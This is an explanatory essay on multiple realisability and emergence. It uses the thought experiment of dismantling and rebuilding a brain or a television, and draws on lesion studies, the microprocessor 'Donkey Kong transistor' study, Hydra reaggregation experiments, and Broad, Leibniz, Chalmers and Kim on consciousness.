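# Multiple realisability and the thought experiment of taking apart and rebuilding a brain or a television

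## The thought experiment and the terms needed to judge it

Multiple realisability is the thesis that one kind of mental state, such as pain or hunger, can occur in physically different kinds of system. Philosophers began using it in the 1960s to argue against the theory that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state. It has since been important in arguments about whether anything other than a brain could have a mind.

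If someone takes a television apart, the picture disappears, but it returns when the set is put back together, plugged in and given a signal. Now suppose someone could separate a human brain into its cells without harming any of them, then put every cell back, rejoin every connection and restart the brain. Would consciousness return, as the picture does? If so, what did the assembled brain have that the heap of cells lacked?

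The television version is a common illustration with no known author or standard text. The nearest classic treatment of the brain version is Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981), which describes imaginary scientists who divide a man's brain into ever smaller pieces while keeping its cells firing in the original pattern. Lloyd's related piece, *Is the Mind Physical?*, uses an imagined experiment on a conscious brain to examine the doctrine that the mind is physical.

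### The two cases in stages

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron "fires" when charged particles flow through channels in its membrane and produce a brief electrical event called an action potential, or "spike". The Queensland Brain Institute's *Action potentials and synapses* explains that the spike releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, at the synapse, the junction between two neurons. The neurotransmitter either helps or hinders the next neuron in firing. Each neuron receives hundreds of these inputs, and the balance between them determines whether it fires. According to the Queensland Brain Institute, a single spike also releases neurotransmitter at hundreds of the neuron's own synapses, so it affects hundreds of other cells.

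Scientific American's *The brain, solved* puts the human brain at more than 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, or over a thousand synapses per neuron. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asked whether anyone knows the number of neurons, and Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the figure against the older one of 100 billion. The thought experiment does not depend on the exact count, but the scale shows how far the procedure is from being practicable. An international consortium took years to fully map a fruit fly's brain, which has 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, and reassembling a brain would require far more than a map.

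Here are the brain and the television side by side. Each step removes more parts until they are all scattered, and then the steps are reversed.

| Stage | Television | Brain | What has changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working | Picture on the screen | Neurons fire and affect one another; the person is conscious | Nothing yet |
| Switched off | Dark screen, every part and wire in place | No firing, every neuron and synapse in place | Power has gone |
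| Cut from its signals | No aerial or cable | No input from eyes, ears or body | Incoming signals have gone |
| Connections severed | Cut wires, but every component where it was | Neurons unable to affect one another, but each where it was | Causal connection has gone |
| Parts scattered | Components in different rooms | Each neuron intact in its own dish | Spatial arrangement has gone |
| Parts back in place | Components in the case, wires still cut | Neurons in position, synapses still broken | Spatial arrangement has returned |
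| Connections restored | A complete set, still dark | A complete brain, still silent | The parts can affect one another again |
| Power and signals restored | The picture returns | Firing resumes, and perhaps consciousness | Activity has returned, with its timing |

Some of these changes could also happen alone, and the two cases then begin to differ. A television with power but no aerial has a lit screen and no programme, whereas dreaming suggests that a brain with power but hardly any input can still be conscious. Scientific American notes that some strange form of consciousness persists in dreams although very little reaches the brain from outside.

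The table also separates cutting connections from moving parts, which usually happen together when something is dismantled. An electrician could cut every wire in a television without moving a single component, and the picture would vanish. If the electrician instead moved the circuit boards into different rooms and joined them with long leads that neither weakened nor delayed the signals, the picture would stay. Position therefore matters in a television only insofar as it affects the connections between parts. The same may well be true of neurons, but the television example doesn't establish this.

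### What the procedure removes, and what it leaves alone

Seven conditions are in play:

- Parts: whether the components are present and intact.
- Arrangement: where each part lies in relation to the others.
- Causal connection: whether activity in one part brings about activity in another.
- Timing: whether events occur in the right order and at the right intervals.
- Power: the supply of energy, which is electricity for the set and mainly oxygen and glucose for the brain.
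- Incoming signals: whatever reaches the system from outside.
- Material: what the parts consist of.

"Organisation" means how the parts are arranged and how they affect one another, whatever they are made of. Much of the list has a counterpart in Zuboff's story, where a worried scientist named Cassander objects each time his colleagues do away with another normal condition of experience: first the nearness of the brain's two halves, then the causal connection between them, then their synchronised firing, then their spatial layout.

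The table has no row for timing because a stopped system has no timing. Timing matters once the system runs, and it would matter a great deal if someone tried to run the brain while its parts were still far apart.

Material is missing from the table for a different reason, which is that the procedure doesn't change it. The same neurons that came out of the skull go back in, so even a perfect reassembly that left the patient able to talk would not show whether silicon could have done the same job. Testing that requires a different experiment, in which the replacement parts are made of a different material.

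### Five terms

The word "consciousness" has several uses, and only one makes the rebuilt brain puzzling. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, use it to mean that there is "something it is like" to be the system in question, a phrase they take from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. The feeling of a scraped knee is an example. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish this from access consciousness, in which information is available to a system for reasoning, speech and action, and from self-consciousness, the awareness of oneself as the subject of experience. If the owner of the rebuilt brain answers questions sensibly, access consciousness has clearly returned. The puzzle is whether there is also something it is like to give those answers.

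Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causal role, meaning its relations to inputs, outputs and other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately crude account of pain. Pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. If a certain kind of nerve activity does all this in humans, it is the realiser of pain in humans, meaning the physical state that plays the role. A creature with quite different insides would also be in pain if one of its states played the same role.

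Computational functionalism is the narrower view that the causal role that matters is carrying out the right computation. Gidon, Aru and Larkum describe it as the view that consciousness emerges when the right computations occur, in a machine or in a brain. Early versions modelled the mind on a table of rules, each of the form "if the machine is in this state and receives this input, it goes into that state and produces that output". A procedure for sorting a list is a simple example of a computation. Two laptops of different makes can follow the same procedure, step for step. But a different procedure can produce the same sorted list, so computational functionalists must decide whether the steps matter. Campero and colleagues explain that some versions require only the right outputs for the right inputs, while others require the right steps in between.

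A functionalist can reject computational functionalism. Chandaria and colleagues give the example of a biological functionalist, for whom the role of pain includes its effects on hormones and on how the body regulates itself. Processing data would not be enough to fill that role.

Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives memory as an example of multiple realisability, since humans remember using the hippocampus and bees using the mushroom bodies, which are very different structures. He contrasts memory with water, which has only one physical realiser, as all water is H2O and all H2O is water. Televisions are multiply realisable because a cathode-ray tube and a liquid-crystal panel can show the same football match by different physics. Mousetraps are too, an everyday example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* credits to the philosophers Ned Block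 and Jerry Fodor. These examples do not show that consciousness is multiply realisable.

Substrate independence is the claim that any material will do for consciousness if it is organised in the right way. This is stronger than multiple realisability, which requires only that a mental state have two different realisers. Both could consist of living neurons, as they do in humans and bees. The usual example of substrate independence is a computer. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Nick Bostrom treats carbon-based neural networks as inessential and says that silicon processors "could in principle do the trick as well". His claim is slightly more cautious than the general one, because it covers a "broad class" of physical substrates rather than every substance.

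Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, sets out a demanding standard for being "rightly organised", which he finds in the work of the philosopher David Chalmers. Two systems meet the standard only if they can be divided into components with the same causal dependencies among inputs, internal states and outputs. The match must be fine enough to give both systems exactly the same capacities for behaviour. The systems must also enter corresponding states at corresponding times, so a slower copy fails.

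Mogensen also points out that the claim is conditional. It could be true that anything meeting the standard would be conscious even if only neurons and their supporting cells can meet it. Similarly, nobody can build a working television out of butter, but if butter could do everything the circuits do, the picture would be just as good. A critic of substrate independence may therefore be objecting either that other materials cannot achieve the organisation or that they could achieve it and still lack consciousness. Mogensen sketches a biological view that leads to the second objection. On this view, consciousness essentially is a particular organisation of neural tissue, much as water essentially is the liquid form of H2O, and a substance that merely behaved like water would not be water.

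### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Would it work?" hides three different questions about the rebuilt brain.

On most positions in the philosophy of mind, consciousness would return if a brain were rebuilt from its original parts, exact down to the strength of every synapse. Physicalists hold that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference, and an exact rebuild leaves the brain in the same physical state as before. Chandaria and colleagues describe a form of dualism on which experience is something over and above the physical but is tied to it by natural laws. If those laws depend on the brain's present state, the experience would return on this view too. The clearest dissenters think consciousness depends on an immaterial soul, so they can doubt whether the soul would come back with the cells. Most people who consider the case therefore answer "yes" because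 of what they already believe about minds and brains, not because of anything they learn from the thought experiment.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers observes that accepting that experience arises from physical systems leaves open which of their physical properties are responsible. The candidates include biochemical properties, quantum-mechanical properties and the brain's abstract causal organisation, which Chalmers favours. A brain rebuilt from its own cells has all of these properties again, so its recovery could not show which of them are responsible, or whether a brain made of other materials would do as well.

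Consciousness might return without the original person returning. *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) treats a brain that someone shuts down and restarts as equivalent to an exact copy of that brain. It concludes that a new consciousness is at work after the restart and that the original one never wakes up. The paper thus answers "yes" to whether consciousness returns and "no" to whether the original person does. In *Individual Identities*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky imagines replacing every brain cell with a chip and grants that the new machine would reproduce the same processes. He thinks that whether it would be the same as you depends on what one means by "same". The television comparison helps little here, because hardly anyone cares whether the picture that comes back is the same picture or a new one just like it.

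### Observing the outcome

One difference between the two cases affects every later use of the comparison. Anyone in the room can see whether the television has a picture, but other people have to infer whether the rebuilt brain is conscious from what the person says and does, or from measurements that researchers first linked to consciousness in people who could report their experiences.

That inference can fail in both directions. A patient with complete locked-in syndrome, an example from Chandaria and colleagues, is conscious but shows none of the behavioural signs, and a determined stoic can hide severe pain. Conversely, a good actor can produce all the signs of pain without feeling any. Chandaria and colleagues raise the same worry about AI systems, which will produce human-like reports whether or not they have the usual underlying states, because developers train them to reproduce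 human conversation.

A bare brain cannot speak. The stock reply from the scientists in Zuboff's story is that if someone attached a mouth to the brain parts, their friend would tell everyone about the fun he was having. This proves less than they suppose, because the neurons driving a mouth determine what it says. If reassembly restores all the causal relations among the neurons, the mouth will say "I'm awake, I can see you", even on a theory according to which consciousness has not returned. The words are good evidence that the organisation is back, but inferring consciousness from that organisation requires a further premise.

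The premise is not hard to grant in the plain case, where the brain has its own cells, connections and blood supply. People accept the reports of such a brain whenever someone wakes up, and it would be odd to reject this one's because of its history. The same reports deserve more caution when they come from silicon chips, or from neurons that electrodes force to fire in a set order, because there is no agreed case of either kind to check them against.

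## What taking a system apart reveals about its parts

No component of a television shows a picture by itself on a workbench, and presumably no neuron would be conscious alone in a dish. It does not follow that the components matter little, or that the picture must have come from something else.

Addition is an easier example than a television picture because engineers understand every step of it. In a processor, a few transistors make up a logic gate, and several gates make up an adder, which computes sums. Each transistor is a switch in which the voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. No single transistor can add, but an adder consists only of transistors and the wires between them. A transistor removed from the circuit can still switch, but nothing triggers the switching or receives the result.

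Similarly, a neuron in a dish could still fire if stimulated, but its firing would affect no other neuron. The lack of consciousness in the dish is therefore not evidence that neurons are irrelevant to consciousness, or that they are sufficient for it. Engineers can work out from a wiring diagram that an adder will add, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone could derive consciousness from a diagram of the brain. A radio's loose parts are silent too, even though its programme comes from outside the radio, and some people think the brain receives consciousness in a similar way.

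### Removing one part at a time

Neurologists have learned much of what they know about brain regions from patients who lost one region while the rest of the brain kept working. The British psychologist Richard Gregory argued in 1961 that such cases are easy to misread. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, he used the example of a radio to explain why.

Removing a component from a working radio can make the radio howl. The remaining components still have power and still affect one another, but each now works differently because its surroundings have changed. Together they form a different circuit, which produces the howl. An engineer therefore cannot conclude from the howl alone that the missing component was a howl suppressor. To find out what the component did, the engineer has to know how the original circuit worked.

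An amplifier howls when some of its output leaks back into its input and gets amplified over and over. A resistor that sets the strength of the amplification may also, as a side effect, keep the leak too weak to build up. Removing the resistor would then make the television howl, although the designer put it there to set the amplification.

Gregory's example involves a new symptom, but the same reasoning applies when something disappears. If someone removes the fuse from a television's plug, the picture vanishes, but the fuse has no special role in producing pictures. A kettle would also stop working without its fuse.

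Others saw the problem before Gregory. Early in the twentieth century, the neurologist Francis Walshe argued that if a car clunks because a gear has broken teeth, nobody should infer that the gear's purpose is to prevent clunking. *Modeling and Theories of Pathophysiology and Physiology of the Basal Ganglia–Thalamic–Cortical System* applies this argument to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. A stroke there can cause involuntary movements, and some models of the region rest on the inference that the nucleus's function is to prevent them. A century before Walshe, Franz Joseph Gall had objected to the experiments of Pierre Flourens, who cut parts out of animals' brains. According to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*, Gall asked how anyone could remove one part without involving its neighbours, and denied that the loss of a function shows that the missing part alone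 was responsible for it. Gall's own doctrine became phrenology, which Gregory criticised for assigning mental functions to separate places in the brain.

Researchers can still learn about a part by removing it. After surgeons took out much of the medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus, of a patient known as H.M., he had severe difficulty forming new memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* treats this as good evidence that the hippocampus has a crucial role in acquiring memories, while acknowledging that researchers can't rule out every other cause, such as earlier damage. But that role may be like that of an adder, which carries out the arithmetic, or like that of a fuse, which only lets current reach the rest of the television, and the memory loss alone doesn't show which.

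Even the claim that a part is necessary needs care. The neuroscientist Grobstein held that studies of damage can prove a circuit adequate for a behaviour but never necessary to it. He reasoned that damage in one place can alter a distant part, so that a circuit capable of the behaviour survives but no longer produces it. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* accepts this for cases where the effects of damage change with time or circumstances, or where the brain has more than one way of doing the job, but holds that researchers can sometimes infer necessity when the same damage has the same lasting effect in everyone. It also raises the question of whether a lost region was ever necessary if a patient recovers because other circuits adapt.

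In the television case, the missing part is put back, which does not happen in most brain injuries. Surgeons can do something similar with awake patients. *Structure–function relationships across scales* describes how they can use electrodes to disable a small area of the brain temporarily and observe the effect on behaviour. If a patient stopped speaking and then resumed when the current went off, it would be hard to doubt that the area mattered for speech. But removing and replacing a television's fuse would also stop and restore the picture, even though the fuse does not produce it.

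### A microprocessor as a test case

Researchers cannot easily tell how often such inferences fail in the brain, because nobody knows the right answers. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscientists' methods to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 from early home computers. They used a simulation that another team had built by photographing the chip under a microscope and tracing its 3,510 transistors and all their connections. The simulation tracked the voltage on every wire. The chip ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which stood in for an animal's behaviours.

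As an equivalent of brain damage, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on. They counted a game as lost if the system failed to draw its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors, about 44 per cent of the total, stopped all three games, while disabling any one of a similar number had no effect on any of them. For another 200, disabling any one stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped exactly one.

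A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have called some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and have no special connection with Donkey Kong. That game happened to fail without a particular operation, while the others reached their first frame. Gregory's point also applies to the method, since a transistor stuck on differs from an absent one because it sends a constant false signal to its neighbours. The games may have failed because of that signal rather than the loss of the transistor's normal function.

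Other standard methods did little better. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of them directly helped set it. A statistical test for the direction of influence between regions correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where results build up. For Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

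Before they began the study, Jonas and Kording had every part, every connection and a working copy of the chip, which is as much as the scientists in the thought experiment would have after a perfect reassembly. They could run the chip, but their methods still did not reveal how it worked.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge limits to the comparison. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, brains have more redundancy than chips, and other brain regions can take over after damage. They also studied only the first seconds of three games, each of which uses many operations at once. They expect that damaging the chip would have been more informative if it had repeated a single operation. The study shows how a clean experiment with a clear result can still suggest the wrong function, but given these limits, it doesn't show that removing parts of a brain is useless.

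### Hydra: a nervous system that reassembles

Nobody has separated a mammal's brain into cells and rebuilt it, and experiments that cool or vitrify brains leave the connections in place. The closest experiments to a literal disassembly use Hydra, a freshwater animal a few millimetres long. Its body is a tube with a mouth and tentacles at one end and a foot at the other. It has a loose net of neurons spread through its body wall but no brain.

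In *Regeneration of Hydra from Reaggregated Cells* (1972), Gierer, Berking and colleagues soaked Hydra in a culture medium for about half an hour, then forced them repeatedly through the narrow opening of a pipette. This separated nearly all the nerve cells from one another, although some of the epithelial cells that form the body wall stayed in small clusters. They let the larger clumps sink, then spun the remaining cells into lumps in a centrifuge. In slices of the fresh lumps, the different cell types appeared to be randomly arranged.

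Lumps of 50,000 to 300,000 Hydra cells always regenerated. Only 10 to 50 per cent of lumps with 20,000 cells did, and smaller lumps formed only hollow spheres. A mature Hydra has about 100,000 cells, so the large lumps held enough for several animals, and several eventually grew out of them.

In *Ensemble synchronization in the reassembly of Hydra's nervous system*, Lovas and Yuste (2021) repeated the procedure with Hydra genetically modified so that their neurons glow when active. They filmed the lumps for 30 minutes at a time over three days. The two studies used different preparations, so the times in the table correspond only roughly.

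| Time after dissociation | Body (Gierer and colleagues) | Neurons (Lovas and Yuste) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 8 hours | A firm lump with a smooth surface | Active, but without coordination |
| About 24 hours | A hollow sphere begins to form | Small groups are active together |
| About 48 hours | Tentacle buds, irregularly spaced | Larger local groups, which begin to overlap |
| About 72 hours | Mouth regions appear | Rhythms across the whole body |
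| 5 to 6 days | The animal can eat | No recordings |

By 72 hours, the two main rhythms of an intact Hydra had returned in five of six experiments. One of these rhythms accompanies the contractions that shorten the body. Its bursts were more frequent than in intact animals and had fewer pulses each, but they took up about the same total time.

At eight hours, the neurons were alive and active but did not produce the body-wide rhythm. They produced it later, after the way they affected one another had changed. Most of the growth of their fibres was over by 48 hours, before the rhythm spread across the body, so Lovas and Yuste attribute the last stage to a strengthening of existing connections. Their evidence is indirect, because they counted two neurons as connected if they were active together more often than expected by chance, and did not measure the synapses themselves. They also note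 that when researchers graft halves of two Hydra together, the halves synchronise within hours, which suggests that much of the three days is taken up with rebuilding local order that grafting leaves intact.

This still differs greatly from the thought experiment, in which scientists return every cell to its old position. The Hydra cells organise themselves, and Gierer and colleagues found that only about a third of them remained after two days. Using a radioactive label, they estimated that somewhat more than half of the nerve cells at that point were new, having developed from stem cells. If a television did the same, its components would move into place unaided, half of its circuits would be new, and the result might be several small televisions.

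The cells do keep some information about where they came from. Gierer and colleagues stacked lumps of cells from the head and from the middle of the body. Tentacles grew wherever the head cells were, whether at both ends of the stack or in the middle. Scattering the cells had destroyed the animal's arrangement but not everything that helps to produce it, which is another difference from a television.

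Neither team trained the animals beforehand or tested them for anything they had learned, so there is no evidence that an earlier memory survived. A person whose neurons formed a new working network in this way might have lost everything stored in the old connections. The experiments also have no bearing on consciousness, because the return of a contraction rhythm is not evidence of experience or of a mind returning.

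Later work has followed individual neurons as they join a circuit. Escobar, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Terminal differentiation precedes functional circuit integration in the peduncle neurons*, cut five Hydra in half and watched the upper halves grow new feet. One fluorescent marker lit up when a new cell had become a particular type of foot neuron, and another showed the cell's activity. They measured how closely the activity of pairs of neurons matched, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.19 four hours before the first foot neurons appeared and 0.25 when they appeared. It reached 0.63 four to eight hours later, compared with 0.84 in one uninjured animal. For several hours, then, the foot had neurons of the right type in the right place that were not yet working together.

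### Hydra with parts of its network missing

Experiments on Hydra also show why it is hard to tell whether a part is necessary by removing it. Badhiwala, Primack and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple neuronal networks coordinate Hydra mechanosensory behavior*, removed different regions of the body and recorded the animals' contractions. Hydra could still coordinate spontaneous contractions if they kept either the dense group of neurons near the mouth or the one in the foot, although the group near the mouth mattered more. An experimenter who removed only one of these regions might conclude that its neurons were unnecessary for contraction, even though the animal needs at least one of the two groups. The regions were less interchangeable in responses to touch, since Hydra without the mouth region responded much less.

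Researchers can even remove all of a Hydra's neurons. Hanson (2023), in *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system*, reviews experiments, most of them decades old, in which researchers used drugs, heat or radiation to eliminate the stem cells that produce neurons. Over several weeks the existing neurons disappeared too. The animals survived if someone fed them by hand. They could still produce buds, which is how Hydra reproduce without sex, and regrow a head, though this took a day longer than usual. But their bodies were swollen, with short tentacles at irregular intervals, and their buds often failed to detach. When researchers grafted in tissue that supplied new stem cells, the normal form returned.

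At first the hand-fed animals without neurons also grew and budded faster than normal ones. Neurons may help to regulate growth, but this result doesn't establish that they suppress it, just as the radio's howling didn't establish that its missing part suppressed howling. The stem cells that produce neurons also produce Hydra's stinging cells, gland cells and germ cells, so the experiments removed those too, and the grafts that restored the animals brought all of them back together.

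## Whether consciousness emerges from the arrangement of the parts

People who compare the brain to a television often want to show that consciousness comes from the arrangement of the brain's parts. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a brain's parts lie scattered, there is no consciousness.
2. When the same parts are back in place and the brain is running, there is.
3. So the arrangement of the parts makes the difference.

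The first premise sounds like common sense. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Consciousness is composed of non-consciousness* gives everyday parallels: a chair's springs and cushions are not chairs, a single car is not traffic, and the molecules in a living cell are not alive. It would be surprising if consciousness were an exception.

The second premise is an assumption, because nobody has ever rebuilt a brain. Ordinary growth supports something close to it. Every human brain developed from a fertilised egg and a supply of food, so matter that was presumably not conscious has formed conscious brains billions of times. But cells in an embryo multiply, specialise and connect during the same months, so we can't tell from growth which of these changes mattered for consciousness.

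The imagined reassembly has the same fault. It restores connection, power, signals and timing along with arrangement, so it cannot show which of them makes the difference. A rebuilt brain that nobody has restarted has its arrangement back but is presumably not conscious, so arrangement alone is not enough. A better experiment would keep each neuron in its own dish and join them all with long artificial fibres, like the television with its circuit boards in different rooms. If consciousness returned, it would depend on how the neurons were connected rather than where they were.

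A more careful version of the argument is that consciousness depends on how the neurons are organised. Even this leaves open whether it also depends on what the neurons are made of, since taking the brain apart and rebuilding it never changes their material.

### Broad's definition of emergence

Even if consciousness depends on organisation, it is unclear what kind of dependence this is. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers contrasts two possibilities. The link may be necessary, so that consciousness is nothing over and above the physical process, or it may be a law of nature that could have been otherwise, like the law of gravity. Arguments about emergence are mostly about which of these is right.

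In *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), the British philosopher C. D. Broad compared three explanations of why living bodies behave so differently from other matter. Some vitalists, such as Hans Driesch, believed that a living body contains a special component, an "entelechy", which dead matter lacks. Mechanists believed that someone who knew enough about the body's chemistry and structure could deduce its behaviour. Emergentists agreed with the mechanists that there was no extra component but denied that anyone could make the deduction. Broad criticised the idea of entelechies, remarking that chemists can move a group of atoms from one compound to another and see which properties go with it, but nobody can move an entelechy from a living man into a corpse. In the case of the brain, an immaterial soul would be a special component of this kind.

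Broad writes R(A, B, C) for a whole that consists of parts A, B and C in the relation R. His emergentist makes four claims:

- There are such wholes.
- Every whole with the same kinds of parts in the same kind of relation has certain characteristic properties.
- A, B and C can also occur in wholes where they are not in the relation R.
- Nobody could deduce the characteristic properties, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes that do not have the form R(A, B, C).

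A mechanist accepts the first three claims and rejects the fourth, but taking something apart and rebuilding it tests only the first three. Scattering the parts shows that they can exist outside the relation R, and repeated rebuilding would show that the property comes back whenever the relation does. Even a thousand successful rebuilds of a brain would not show whether anyone could have deduced its consciousness beforehand.

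Broad's fourth claim mentions other wholes because knowledge of separate parts is never enough for a prediction. If two taps each deliver ten litres a minute when running alone, they won't necessarily deliver twenty together. They may share a pipe and each run more slowly when both are on. If one runs hot and the other cold, mixing the water changes its volume. Anyone who predicts the total relies on a rule of combination learned from other cases.

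Television engineers can measure a transistor on a workbench, and they know from other circuits the rules for how currents and voltages combine. With these and a wiring diagram, they can work out which points on the screen will light up for a given signal. Broad observed that someone who had never seen a clock could likewise predict its behaviour from its construction. The television's picture is therefore not emergent in Broad's sense, although no component has a picture of its own.

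A scientist with enough computing power might predict every spike in the rebuilt brain, and every word its owner would say, from the behaviour of single neurons and small groups of them, but might not be able to predict the owner's experience. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can see atoms directly and do any calculation. If mechanists are right about chemistry, the archangel could deduce that ammonia has three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, that it dissolves readily in water, and that it causes certain changes in the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves. But Broad thought the archangel could not deduce that ammonia has a smell, or what the smell is like, without smelling it or hearing about it from someone else.

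The archangel could likewise deduce which wavelengths of light leave the television screen but, on Broad's view, could not deduce how red looks to the viewer. The picture seems easy to deduce because engineers only need to predict the pattern of light.

Broad also treated chemical compounds as the most plausible example of emergent behaviour, since nobody in 1925 could deduce the properties of silver chloride from those of silver and chlorine. That example is less convincing now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, emergentism began to lose its popularity soon afterwards, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry eroded the boundaries between the sciences. It is risky to conclude that something can never be deduced because nobody can deduce it yet. The ammonia example is harder to dismiss in this way, because Broad supposes that the archangel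 knows all of chemistry and still expects it to be unable to deduce the smell.

### Weak emergence and Leibniz's mill

Most writers would now call the television's picture weakly emergent, meaning that its parts lack it but someone could in principle derive it from the parts and their arrangement. The physics blog Backreaction (2020) gives the example of electrical conductivity, which a single electron doesn't have. Similarly, someone who took a painting apart into elementary particles wouldn't find its colour among them. Physicists can still explain both properties by how particles interact.

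In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) uses the term more narrowly. He calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rules governing the small parts, the starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulating the system step by step. His main example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. The rules contain nothing about movement, but they produce "gliders", patterns of five living cells that travel diagonally across the grid, one cell every four steps.

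Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, grows wildly and throws off gliders. Nobody knows a short cut for finding out whether it will grow for ever, so one has to run the game, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau stresses that the need for simulation is a fact about the system, so even a being who could calculate at any speed would have to go through the steps. A television picture probably doesn't meet this stricter standard, because engineers have plenty of short cuts, but the firing of billions of neurons may well meet it.

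Weak emergence helps answer a much older argument. In the *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until a visitor could walk inside it as if into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception has no mechanical explanation. Duncan remarks in *Leibniz’s Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that it is not clear how the argument works, and its interpreters disagree.

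If Leibniz meant only that the visitor would see no perception among the parts, the argument fails. A television's circuit boards produce its picture, but a visitor walking among them in an enlarged set would find no picture there. The cells of the Game of Life produce gliders, but someone standing on one cell would only see it turn on and off.

But Leibniz wrote that nothing in the mill would *explain* a perception, which is harder to answer. A visitor who understood electronics could explain a television's picture from its circuit boards, but it is far from obvious that understanding neurons would let a visitor to an enlarged brain explain the smell of ammonia. Read this way, Leibniz anticipated Broad by two centuries, although Broad, unlike Leibniz, did not go on to reject the view that matter gives rise to mind.

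A different reading rests on the unity of the self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind* cites passages in which Leibniz holds that what each person calls "I" is a true unity, which no mere assembly of parts could be. SelfAwarePatterns offers brain damage as evidence against this sort of view, since patients with hemispatial neglect lose awareness of one side of their surroundings but not the other. This is a fair objection to the claim that experience can't be lost piece by piece. A follower of Leibniz could still reply that whatever the patient does experience belongs to a single subject.

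### Strong emergence

Experience is strongly emergent if nobody could derive it, even in principle, from the physical facts about the brain. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) believes that consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He gives two main reasons. A colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains could apparently still not deduce what it is like to see red. It also seems coherent to imagine a world physically identical to this one in which nobody is conscious.

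Physicalists have answers to both. They often say that the scientist would gain a new ability, or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, rather than learn a further fact. They answer the imagined world by pointing out that people who know no chemistry can imagine water that isn't H2O, even though there could be no such water. The main dispute is whether consciousness is like water in this respect, and the television example doesn't help settle it.

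Chalmers nevertheless expects an exact duplicate of a brain to have the same experiences as the original. He holds that consciousness supervenes on the physical, meaning that two things cannot differ in consciousness without differing physically. Physicalists agree, but they think the connection could not have been different. For Chalmers it depends on fundamental laws that link physical states to experiences, much as Broad's "trans-ordinal" laws link one level of nature to another. In a world without those laws, the same neurons could fire in the same way with no experience at all. Rebuilding a brain could not settle this disagreement, because the experiment would take place in this world, under whatever laws it has.

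The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought that Broad's own version was incoherent. Kim (2009), in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, starts from Broad's belief that the facts and laws about the parts completely determine an emergent property, although even the archangel couldn't deduce it from them. But the archangel never misses a valid deduction, so it could deduce any property that the facts and laws guarantee.

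Chalmers avoids this objection because he holds that the physical facts and the laws of physics determine experience only together with the linking laws. Kim denies that Broad can avoid it in the same way because, as Kim reads him, Broad thinks the same facts determine the property but are not enough to deduce it. This reading may be too strict. Broad describes the law connecting silver chloride with its elements as an ultimate law in its own right, so he may have counted such laws among the things that determine the property.

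### Whether strongly emergent consciousness could do anything

Kim's better-known objection is that strongly emergent properties would have no causal role. Kim (1999) sets it out in general terms in *Making Sense of Emergence*, but it can be illustrated by someone who touches a hot pan, feels pain and pulls her hand away. P is the brain state from which the pain emerges, M is the pain, and P* is the later brain state that moves her hand.

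1. The pain emerges from P, so P is enough to guarantee M.
2. To move the hand, the pain has to bring about P*.
3. If it does, M is enough to guarantee P*.
4. But then P is also enough to guarantee P*, because it guarantees M.
5. So P can explain the movement, and the pain seems to have nothing to add.

One could try to preserve the pain's causal role by treating it as a link in a chain, in which the brain state P causes the pain M, and M causes a later physical state P*. Kim rejects this because he thinks emergence is not a kind of causation. On his view, the pain is present at the same time as P rather than following it as an effect. He concludes that strongly emergent properties, if there are any, cause nothing.

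If this is right, and consciousness is strongly emergent, the person whose brain was rebuilt would say "I'm awake" whether or not her experience had returned. Some philosophers accept this position, known as epiphenomenalism. An awkward consequence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people's experiences would seem to play no part in explaining why they believe they have experiences.

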